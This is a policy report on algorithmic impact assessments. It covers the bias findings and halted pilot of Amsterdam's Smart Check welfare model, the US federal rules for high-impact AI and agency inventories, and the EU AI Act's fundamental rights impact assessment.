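Amsterdam chose the false positive share because officials reasoned that a groundless investigation harms the person investigated, and that this burden should fall equally on all groups. They thought the false discovery rate was more a measure of the model's efficiency. The false positive share is closely tied to the harm, but equalising it can still leave blameless people in one group more likely to be flagged. If the city had brought the non-Dutch share down to the Dutch level of 13.7 per cent, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had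 a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, against 26 per cent for a blameless Dutch applicant, because a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch applicants were blameless.

The last row of the table would not have evened out either. Removing only wrong flags from the non-Dutch group would have lowered its false discovery rate to about 28 per cent, even further below the Dutch rate. As long as the groups differ in this way, a model that makes mistakes cannot satisfy all four measures at once.

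### Correcting the first model

The city tested the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reviewed the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

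The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few governments do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers' bias was in the opposite direction to the model's, and their mistakes affected women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

Smart Check's developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct this. They used reweighting, which makes some training cases count more than others. For example, if 40 of 100 past cases involving people with a Western nationality deserved an investigation, and 60 of 100 involving people with a non-Western nationality did, the developer counts each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83. Each case that did not deserve an investigation counts as 0.83 in the Western group and 1.25 in the other. In the weighted data, half of each group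 deserved an investigation, so the model no longer learns to link this result with nationality through inputs such as the number of addresses. Reweighting does not change the old judgements.

On past data, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often. In the city's internal tests, it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The model was still biased against men, and the gap in false discovery rates had grown. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting increased the difference. The city did not notice because its bias analysis didn't look at whether applicants had children.

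Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, warned officials that even if the model treated migrants fairly as a group, it could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. He said such biases would be hard to detect.

In spring 2023 the city published the model's entry in the Algorithm Register. According to the entry, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than a member of staff at selecting applications to investigate. The entry links to the data protection assessment but not to the FRAIA. In September 2025 it listed the model as "out of use" but still included both claims and no account of what had happened in the pilot.

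### The pilot

Members of Amsterdam's elected city council learned about Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the city was informing her rather than asking her.

The sources give different dates for the pilot. The register lists April to July 2023, and the city's later account lists April to August. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, when the model screened every incoming application. The dates may differ because the pilot began with a stage that covered fewer applications.

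The city wanted to know whether the model was free of bias and whether it did better than caseworkers. By the journalists' account it failed on both counts. It flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also changed direction:

| Stage | More wrong flags by nationality | More wrong flags by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
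| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model flagged applications with a risk score above 0.56. Lighthouse thinks it flagged too many because this threshold was too low, given the unusual training cases, and that the city could have solved the problem by raising it. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The developers had adjusted the model to one set of people and then used it on another, and some of the change may have been chance.

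The city's account of the evaluation, on Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It says the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The page gives no figures that would settle the matter. The sources also disagree about whether the pilot allowed a direct comparison. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications as the model, whereas the methodology says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with. The journalists' account deserves more weight because they published their code and totals, but neither side has a proper side-by-side trial to show whether the model did better or worse than the caseworkers.

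### What 1,600 applications can show

A pilot that finds no cases of a harm among *n* people can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above roughly 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. If the city had watched all 1,600 applicants for something rare and serious, such as an eviction after a groundless investigation, and had seen no cases, it could have ruled out only rates above roughly 3 in 1,600.

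For 1,600 applications, the limit is 0.19 per cent, or about one in 530. A harm that never appeared in the pilot could still affect nine of the next 5,000 applicants. For a subgroup of 80 people, perhaps young migrant mothers, the limit is nearly 4 per cent, and for 20 people it is about 14 per cent. (The shortcut gives 15 per cent, but it is less exact for small numbers.) De Zwart's worry about combinations of characteristics is largely about these small groups.

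The calculation also assumes that somebody checks every case for the harm in question. Officials who weren't comparing parents with other people would have missed the effect on parents even with a thousand more applications.

Comparing two groups takes even more data. Suppose that half the applicants in the pilot were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 men (10 per cent) and about 98 women (12.2 per cent), a rate 22 per cent higher for women. With numbers this small, the 95 per cent range for the true gap runs from about one percentage point higher for men to about five points higher for women, so the model might not be biased against women. If it had wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men and 24.4 per cent of the women, chance would be a less likely explanation, though only just. The city's verdict of "inconclusive" is therefore compatible with the 22 per cent difference that Lighthouse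 Reports found.

The city would have needed about 3,200 men and 3,200 women, four times as many people as it had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap like the first one. De Koning and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought in roughly 4,000 to 6,000 more applications, which might have been enough. But they also wanted to keep refining the model, and results from an old version are weak evidence about a new one.

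An audit of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency in Barcelona, had far more data. Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a jobseeker with a vacancy. Agency staff search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and draw up shortlists for employers. Overall, the sexes seemed to fare equally, since women were 51.5 per cent of those registered and 49.8 per cent of those hired.

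The audit had enough entries to compare women and men within subgroups. For full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9 per cent of the women and 11.9 per cent of the men. Between the ages of 46 and 55, it shortlisted 10.4 per cent of the women and 13.3 per cent of the men. The overall gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although the audit found no record of anyone deliberately changing the system. A pilot of a few months would therefore have found a very different gap depending on the year.

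Even this audit had little data on small groups. Only 285 entries concerned non-binary candidates, and the agency forwarded none of them to an employer. This could be chance, because the agency forwarded only about 0.5 per cent of Spanish candidates, and at that rate there is a 23 per cent chance that none of 285 would be forwarded. The same person can also appear in several entries, so the entries are not independent and contain less information than entries for 285 different people would. The group's low shortlisting rate, 3.5 per cent against 11.9 per cent for men, is stronger evidence of a problem.

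The audit had more data only because the agency had already made five years of decisions about real jobseekers. It also couldn't establish who or what had caused the gaps, because it had no information on qualifications, a quarter of the entries did not record gender, and TalentClue's owner kept its matching method secret. Amsterdam had less data, but it controlled the model and could still stop the project.

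### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The council held a technical session on the evaluation in March 2024 and endorsed his decision on 17 April.

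The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The estimate is rough because existing staff did most of the work. If the projected savings had been realistic, the model would have paid for itself in about three months.

People who followed the project draw different lessons from it. One is that the assessment worked. A court had to tell South Wales Police that it should have checked its software for bias, whereas Amsterdam ran the check itself. The responsible politician, Groot Wassink, acted on the result after the model had screened no more than a few months' applications. The earlier approvals and the tests on past data had favoured going ahead, so without a live trial the city would probably have introduced the model. Groot Wassink's reasons were partly political, as he told the council that other parties "would have rightly criticized me" for continuing.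 That hardly diminishes the achievement, because an assessment can hardly work unless somebody fears the consequences of ignoring it.

De Zwart, by contrast, thinks the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still went on with "fundamentally a bad idea", since nobody can properly judge people's future conduct from data about the past. Amnesty International, in *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which covers risk profiling by governments in nine countries, calls the practice a smokescreen for structural discrimination and inequality. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, observe that most studies of such algorithms try to make them fairer or more accurate, and that few examine the decision to rank people in the first place.

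The timetable supports this criticism. The Participation Council said in March 2022 that the experiment should end, and the elected councillors heard of it a year later, when the model was ready. Even a perfect pilot would not have answered the Participation Council's complaint about proportionality, which did not depend on error rates. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether the money could have paid for staff to talk to people in person. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build a model to find residents who are entitled to welfare and never apply. The city should have considered these alternatives in 2019 or 2020, when they would have been easy to discuss. De Koning says in its defence that the city wanted to find out whether the idea would work and was prepared to drop it. That justifies running a pilot, but not leaving the elected council out until the pilot was about to begin.

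Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, is also uneasy, because ending the project meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans, and notes that nobody had tried systematically to correct the caseworkers' bias. Van der Vliet agrees that the existing system discriminates and says the Participation Council had always said so, but she doesn't accept this as an argument for the model.

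Berkers and Chen are right that the model should be compared with current practice rather than with perfection. Their argument would be stronger if the pilot had shown the model to be less biased than the caseworkers, but it didn't. Their argument also means that the city has to address bias among its own staff. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

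Complaints reveal little about discrimination by welfare staff. *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter from Gemeente Amsterdam to the city council, reports 301 complaints about how welfare staff treated people from 2021 to 2023. The city does not sort complaints by type, and only four since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their description. According to the letter, a second employee checks every decision on an application. The municipality also announces a pilot in which investigators would look into some people at random, alongside those who had aroused suspicion. Random checks would show how often files that nobody suspected contain problems, which neither the caseworkers' records nor the 3,400 cases behind Smart Check could show.

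## United States federal agencies: assessments for "high-impact" AI

United States federal agencies must stop using an AI system that could seriously affect people's rights or safety if they have not put the required safeguards in place. This requirement comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Like Canada's directive, it is an internal rule of the executive branch rather than a law, though Congress does require agencies to keep an inventory of their AI.

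### Two memos

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, introduced the assessments under President Biden. It set minimum safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, including an impact assessment. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the assessment had to record the system's purpose and expected benefit, its risks and how the agency would address them, and whether the data were good enough for that purpose.

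President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the memo, and on 3 April 2025 OMB replaced the memo with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). The new memo merges the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the guidance as similar to what came before, and much of the earlier procedure remains.

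The memos differ more on consulting the people affected. In 2024, OMB told agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about AI that could affect their rights. The 2025 memo requires only that end users and the public have "an option" to submit feedback, where appropriate, and that agencies use what they receive. It recommends several methods, including watching people use the system, comment forms and public hearings, and leaves the choice to the agency. Officials can therefore post a form on a website instead of seeking out the people affected. A form may work for a chatbot, whose users know it exists, but it won't reach many people whom a program scores without their knowledge.

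### What counts as high-impact

Under the 2025 memo, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to jobs, housing, credit, education and government services.

OMB lists 15 categories of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include detecting benefit fraud, forecasting crime, recognising faces in public places, assessing the risk posed by visa and asylum applicants, diagnosing patients and screening job applicants. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing why the use doesn't meet the definition. Having a person make the final decision isn't enough, because OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

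A system like Amsterdam's Smart Check could be classified either way under this definition. Fraud detection is on the list, but Smart Check only selected applications for people to examine. An American agency with a similar model could argue that the investigator's findings were the principal basis for refusing a benefit. A critic could reply that the model's flag was the principal basis for the investigation, which is itself an action that affects someone's privacy. The agency decides which reading to adopt, though the critic's seems better because the definition covers actions as well as decisions.

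The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow its safeguards. It also excludes programs that only apply rules written by people. Avola, the Dutch welfare program, would therefore need no assessment under the memo, although Canada's federal government would require one. Federal testing of frontier models before release is a separate activity.

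### From the first test to the signature

For a high-impact system, the agency has to take these steps:

1. It tests the system before deployment in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world, and plans how to reduce the risks. If the provider won't share its code, model or data, the agency can send the system queries and study the answers, or give the provider test data and ask for the results.
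2. It writes the impact assessment. This covers the system's purpose and its benefits compared with the existing process, the quality of the data and what they contain about legally protected groups, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the planned mitigation, the costs and savings, and a schedule for reassessment.
3. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment and notes any gaps.
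4. The official responsible receives the reviewer's comments and signs to accept the risk.
5. Once the system is running, the agency monitors it, trains the staff who use it, provides human oversight and, where appropriate, gives people a human review and a chance to appeal.

One strength of the second step is that the agency must also consider the effects of *not* using AI. The data scientist Loek Berkers was concerned about those effects when Amsterdam dropped its model.

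The third and fourth steps are weaker than their Canadian counterparts. Canada's guide recommends reviewers from outside the department, while OMB asks for review by a colleague. Canada requires approval from more senior officials as the risk rises, but OMB wants agencies to let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level". The official who signs may then know the system, but may also be the person who wanted it, and OMB encourages agencies to choose officials who answer for the project's results. The memo does not require agencies to publish the assessments.

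### Exemptions

An agency has four ways to use AI in sensitive work without completing every step. Its chief AI officer, a post OMB requires, is involved in three of them.

| Reason for the exemption | Who decides | What the agency must publish |
|---|---|---|
| The use is not high-impact and is in none of the 15 categories | The agency, in an internal review | Its classification in the inventory |
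| The use is in one of the 15 categories but does not meet the definition | An official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | A summary with the reason |
| The use is a pilot of limited scale and duration | The chief AI officer, who certifies it | Its entry in the inventory |
| The agency waives one or more safeguards | The chief AI officer in person, after a written risk assessment | A summary with the reason |

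A waiver is allowed only if a safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The chief AI officer has to report it to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still justified. These conditions are fairly strict. The condition for pilots, that they be "limited", is looser because OMB doesn't define the term. Amsterdam's pilot, which showed signs of bias, might well have qualified. OMB does ask agencies running pilots to apply the safeguards where practicable and to let people opt out when possible.

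Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the safeguards for their high-impact uses. After that, they had to "safely discontinue" any system that didn't comply. OMB can ask for proof, but the memo sets no penalty and assigns no outside body to check.

### What the inventories contain

The public inventories give the best overview of compliance. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The inventory grew from 710 entries to 2,133 and then to 3,611. Because uses of AI have no permanent number, the researchers matched entries by title and description, partly by hand. They found 1,332 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025.

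The 2025 inventory contained nothing about potential impacts for 102 of the high-impact uses already in operation, or 44.9 per cent. These figures imply a total of about 227 such uses, some 6 per cent of all entries. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to former members of the armed forces, accounted for 94 of the 102. Agencies had established training for the staff who operate the system in only 18.1 per cent of the high-impact uses. The Justice Department described its training as in progress in every case, and the VA left the training question blank for all of its uses.

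There is even less information on the impact assessments themselves. Agencies had to answer the question about them in both years for only 26 of the matched uses. They answered it both times for 17, but for the other nine they answered in 2024 and left it blank in 2025. An answer doesn't necessarily mean that the agency had finished an assessment.

Some of the blanks were temporary. The researchers used the files as they stood in April 2026, the month of the deadline, and the VA later completed the answers for most of its uses and moved the rest into categories that did not require any. Readers of the combined inventory that OMB publishes can't tell which blanks were late paperwork and which were missing safeguards. There also appears to be no published government-wide total of completed assessments, waivers or extensions. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, but the public can't learn how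 many of the 227 or so that matter most had an assessment on the day of the deadline.

### Leaving the top category

Nearly everything else depends on whether an agency classifies a use as high-impact. In the 2025 inventory, agencies had to answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for deployed high-impact uses. If an agency lowers a system's classification, it no longer has to answer any of them.

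Das and colleagues could track 272 uses that agencies had classified as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024. A year later, 228 were classified as high-impact, so most agencies did not use the new memo to take their uses out of the category. Agencies put 16 of the other 44 in the group for uses that are presumed high-impact but don't meet the definition, which requires a written reason. They moved the remaining 28 straight to "not high-impact", which doesn't require a reason, and gave none for 18 of them. Agencies may also have moved uses in the other direction, because 143 of the 1,045 uses that were neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting in 2024 were no longer in the equivalent category, "not high-impact", in 2025.

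Agencies' written reasons for deciding that a system was not high-impact were often no more informative. The 109 reasons given in 2025 included only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, saying only that the system did not meet OMB's definition. One of these entries was LexisNexis Accurint, which the department classed as rights-impacting in 2024 but not high-impact in 2025, although it described the system's outputs in the same words both years. The department had left the question about Accurint's impact assessment blank in 2024, and in 2025 the question no longer applied.

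Two offices sometimes classified the same system differently. PATTERN, which calculates how likely a prisoner is to commit another crime, had two entries in 2025, both from the Justice Department. The Office of Justice Programs rated it high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

Other agencies stressed that a person makes the final decision. The Department of Homeland Security wrote that one system's results "can only be utilized for investigative leads", but didn't explain how analysts weigh a match. British police forces have a similar rule for facial recognition, and inspectors found that some investigators didn't know about it. Das and colleagues also point out that a program that sorts cases into those for quick decision and those for close review affects the outcome before anyone opens the file. Agencies had classified almost half of these sorting tools as high-impact.

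### AI in federal hiring

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) addressed the "principal basis" test in August 2026. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memo to the heads of all agencies, OPM director Kupor (2026) argues that many uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact, even though OMB's list includes "pre-employment screening". OPM consulted OMB on the memo, but the memo's views are not official OMB decisions, and each agency still has to classify its own systems.

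In OPM's view, the question is what actually justifies the decision. If an official examines the evidence independently and reaches a conclusion, the justification comes from the official. If the official merely approves what the software produced, it comes from the software. The memo applies this to common tasks:

| Task | Usually not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a job announcement | The responsible official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | The official adopts it without a substantive, documented review |
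| Drafting qualification requirements or interview questions | Officials check them against the actual duties of the job before use | Nobody does and documents this check |
| Screening résumés for minimum qualifications | An official reviews the whole application and bases the decision on it | Officials in practice approve the output without reviewing the application |
| Proposing which applicants to reject | The official's reasons cite evidence in the application | The official's reasons only repeat the software's |

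This is more careful than the Justice Department's one sentence, because Kupor explicitly rejects the idea that a human signature is enough, and agencies must still check that the software applies the legal preference for veterans correctly and that people with disabilities can use it. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who thinks the clear instructions are generally a step forward. But he finds it striking that software can assess, summarise and recommend candidates without the minimum safeguards, even though its output is bound to strongly influence who gets the job.

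OPM wants the software to save time. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* says it takes 87 days on average to fill a federal job, against a target of 80. Suppose 600 people apply for a post and an official needs ten minutes to read each application, or 100 hours in all. If the official reads only a two-minute summary of each application written by the software, the work takes 20 hours, but the use is then high-impact by OPM's test. If the official reads everything and the software only helps find the right page, each application might take eight minutes, or 80 hours in all. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from skipping the reading that the exemption requires officials to do.

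An official under pressure to fill posts will be tempted to claim the exemption and read only the summaries, which would be hard to detect from the file alone. OPM's condition for résumé screening is that the official would reach the same result from the source documents. An agency could test this by taking 60 of the 600 applications at random, having a second official decide on them without seeing the software's output, and comparing the results. This would be a small addition, since OPM already calls for sampling to establish that the software is accurate.

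Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, says the memo is for agencies that were "overly cautious" and treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. At least one entry in the inventory has the opposite problem. In its entry for an AI résumé screening tool, Homeland Security wrote that "potential impacts will be identified during AI Impact Assessment". Das and colleagues cite this as one of the entries that put off identifying impacts even though the system was already in use.

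### The tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses AI to choose whom to audit, among other things, much like the imaginary tax office at the beginning. Two watchdogs have examined how the IRS manages its use of AI.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active AI uses as of June 2025. Of these, 65 did not have to be made public because they were too sensitive or were research projects. The other 61 match the number FedScoop found for the IRS in the Treasury Department's public inventory, so the public could see just under half. GAO also found that the internal inventory left out some of the agency's AI uses.

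In 2024, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) urged the IRS to speed up its governance efforts in *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated*. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reports on TIGTA's inspection of September 2026. The inspectors interviewed program managers and data scientists and reviewed the information on data checks in the impact assessments. Of five cases, one had documents describing the testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documents.

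Managers in the agency's research and analytics unit told the inspectors that staff had done the checks, and they may well be right. They agreed that better records would probably lead to better decisions about risk, but they had not made better records a priority. Five cases are too few to say much about the whole agency. But the assessment is supposed to inform the official who accepts the risk, and that official can't judge a test knowing only that it took place. In South Wales, Constable Edgell at least left figures that a court could examine.

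The IRS said it had since put the inspectors' recommendations on data quality into practice. It also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) also reports that the agency had not yet assessed the risks in some cases. Under the 2025 memo, the IRS should have stopped using any noncompliant high-impact system in April. Bracken mentions no system that the agency switched off, and the promise to assess systems that are "currently deployed" suggests that they stayed in use.

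IRS policy gives the agency's senior adviser on AI the power to overrule an official who says that a presumed high-impact use isn't one. The adviser can also let a pilot go ahead without some of the safeguards.

The IRS also has fewer people to do the work. Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that, according to the chief information officer, the IRS lost about 40 per cent of its IT staff and about 80 per cent of its executives in 2025. A TIGTA memo cited by FedScoop puts the fall in IT staff at 16 per cent since the start of the Trump administration, so the two figures must cover different people or periods. GAO concluded that the cuts had left the agency without enough skilled employees to develop and support new AI tools. Across the government, nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees left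 in 2025.

Agencies often give staff shortages as a reason for using AI. In the Justice Department's inventory, one office explains that "with limited staff, we use AI to summarize incoming public complaints". The same shortage leaves such an office with few people to test the software or check its summaries.

### What providers tell public buyers

When an agency buys a system, the provider holds much of the information the agency needs for the assessment. OMB requires a summary of the data behind the system and an account of how they were collected and prepared, but its purchasing guidance only encourages agencies to document where the data came from.

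Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied what providers disclose when a public buyer asks. Their material comes from state and local government, where the GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public organisations, created a standard form called the AI FactSheet. The form has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a product's purpose, training data and performance. Providers fill it in voluntarily, and the coalition publishes many of the answers.

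The researchers collected 39 completed forms. Two researchers independently scored each form from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive), then resolved their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from providers and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total.

Providers were best at explaining what their product is for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. One provider wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but did not say what the images showed. Another ten named the type of data, such as old building permit files, but rarely said which towns it came from. A city could not tell from these answers whether the training data included buildings like its own.

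Reporting on performance was no better. Twenty-one forms contained no results, although 18 of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. Others gave a figure without the information needed to interpret it, for example "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the providers reported a test on publicly available data, which would have let buyers compare products. Several answered the question about performance by stating how much working time customers would save.

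The interviews help explain this. Providers regard the form as advertising, since it may be the first thing a customer sees, and they worry about lawsuits and competitors. Buyers want different things. One official was "always thinking about training data" because of the risks to women and people of color, while another didn't want to get technical and only cared whether the product solved the problem. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete.

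The researchers scored how much the providers disclosed, not whether it was true. They worked in partnership with the coalition's leaders, and the forms come from companies that chose to take part. Those companies are probably more open than average, so others may disclose less. But a provider might tell a customer in confidence what it won't publish. One official described a provider that answered more freely once it trusted that the questions weren't a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore see the form as a way to start a conversation, and think buyers also need tests or outside evaluators.

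A federal agency has more bargaining power than a small town, but a vendor can still refuse it information, as NEC refused South Wales Police. OMB's answer, testing the system from the outside, is right in principle because the agency doesn't need to know what went into the system. Sending queries is the safer of the two methods OMB allows. In the other, the provider runs the test, so the agency has to trust the provider's report and make sure the test data don't end up in the training data. Both methods need staff who can design a test, and agencies have been losing them.

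### The argument over lighter rules

The Trump administration's main argument is that caution has drawbacks. In the White House (2025) announcement of the new policy, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in the adoption of AI. Delays harm people as errors do, for example when an applicant waits three months for a job offer or a veteran waits for a benefit. OMB also wants the effort spent on assessment to be proportionate to the risk. It tells agencies to avoid duplicating work by sharing data, code and performance assessments, and by combining approvals for closely related uses with similar risks.

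The case against duplicate reviews is strong. If two offices of the same department can reach opposite conclusions about PATTERN, a single shared review would be cheaper and probably better. Sharing works less well for the parts of an assessment that depend on local conditions. A second agency that buys the same résumé software can rely on the first agency's finding that it reads scanned diplomas, but still needs to check how the software treats its own applicants and how its officials use the output.

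Critics mostly accept that agencies should use AI. Anex-Ries says that agencies can still use a tool labeled high-impact, but that it needs commonsense safeguards. OPM likewise reminds agencies in its memo that the label is not a ban. The disagreement is about who decides that the safeguards aren't needed. Anex-Ries objects that agencies often treat a tool as harmless because it doesn't make the decision, however much it influences the result. Das and colleagues add that agencies give the least explanation when they move a system out of the top category.

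The evidence supports the critics on this point, but it doesn't show that the 2025 memo made things much worse. The safeguards for high-impact systems are still substantial, and agencies also left questions blank under the 2024 rules. A blank answer doesn't prove that a system harmed anyone. The weak point under both memos is that the agency that wants a system also classifies it, and faces few consequences for classifying it wrongly or missing a deadline.

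### What Congress can learn from the record

A congressional committee can use the inventories to see which agencies use AI, what they use it for, and how far they depend on contractors. Dependence on contractors has become easier to see because agencies that had to report who developed a system left the answer blank in fewer than 3 per cent of cases in 2025, down from about one in five in 2024. In 2025, contractors developed 37.3 per cent of the systems, agencies 34.1 per cent, and the two together 26.1 per cent.

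A budget office would have more trouble using the inventory. Many agencies justify a system by the staff time it will save, but OMB no longer asks in it about the computing resources behind the system. Impact assessments must include costs and expected savings, so these figures should exist for high-impact systems, but agencies don't have to publish the files that contain them. Widely used commercial products are even harder to track. In 2025, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but OMB had moved such products to a separate list that records only which common tasks an agency uses them for.

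Following one system over time is the hardest. In 2024, the VA described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score in detail, from laboratory results to social history, and named race, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the factors in the model. In 2025 it left those fields blank. Homeland Security's Hurricane Score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for a person. In its 2024 entry for the score, the department mentioned both false positives and bias, and described a way to contest the outcome. In the 2025 entry, it mentioned false positives but not bias, and stated that the law ruled out an appeal. The department did not explain these changes, and it retired the score in July 2026.

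Das and colleagues recommend giving every AI use a permanent number, keeping old answers visible, and requiring a reason whenever a system enters or leaves the top category. These changes would cost little compared with the systems themselves. But Congress would still rely on what agencies write about their own work, and the watchdogs learned more about the IRS by requesting its files and talking to its staff.

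Congress could start with information the government already has. Agencies must report every waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the evidence for it, and must be ready to show OMB that their high-impact systems comply. A committee could ask OMB how many high-impact systems each agency had on 3 April 2026, how many had a signed assessment, how many had a waiver, and how many the agency switched off.

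## The European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment

The European Union requires harm assessments by law, whereas Canada's directive and the American memo are instructions from a government to its own departments. The EU's law, the AI Act, binds public bodies in all 27 member states and some private companies. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk AI system. The assessment covers the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, equal treatment and social assistance.

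The duty does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law that took effect six days earlier postponed it to December 2027.

### Who has to assess

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and it needs no FRIA. The second is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Under *Article 27* of the Act, which the European Commission has published online, the FRIA applies to all of these uses except critical infrastructure.

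Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). *Recital 96*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, links such services to education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. Banks and insurers must also do a FRIA if they use AI to judge whether people are creditworthy, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Most other companies are exempt. For example, a supermarket chain that uses AI to screen job applicants is using a high-risk system but doesn't have to do a FRIA.

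The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of which public benefits software counts as high-risk. Software that flags applications for investigation is high-risk even if a caseworker takes over afterwards, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. This would cover a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check, whose status under the American "principal basis" test is debatable. Software that translates applications is exempt. Software that summarises medical reports is also exempt if the caseworker reviews the relevant information, although Canada's directive covers such summaries.

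The provider is the first to judge whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in a public EU database, but since the 2026 amendment the entry no longer has to include the reasons. A benefits office that accepts the provider's judgement will not do a FRIA, and an outsider will find it hard to tell whether it should have. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency had already warned that the classification rules could create loopholes without further guidance (FRA, 2025). According to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026), the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline.

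### A benefits office fills in the six parts

Suppose a regional office decides 40,000 housing benefit claims a year and wants to buy software that gives each claim a risk score. High-scoring claims go to an investigator, which delays payment by about six weeks. The office is a public body and the software influences who gets a benefit, so the office must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 of the AI Act lists six things the assessment must contain.

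| Required content | The office's answer | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose | The software scores new claims, an investigator checks those with high scores, and a caseworker decides | The office, once the provider has stated the intended purpose |
| How long and how often | Every working day for three years | The office |
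| The people and groups likely to be affected | Claimants and their families, including many seasonal workers | The office |
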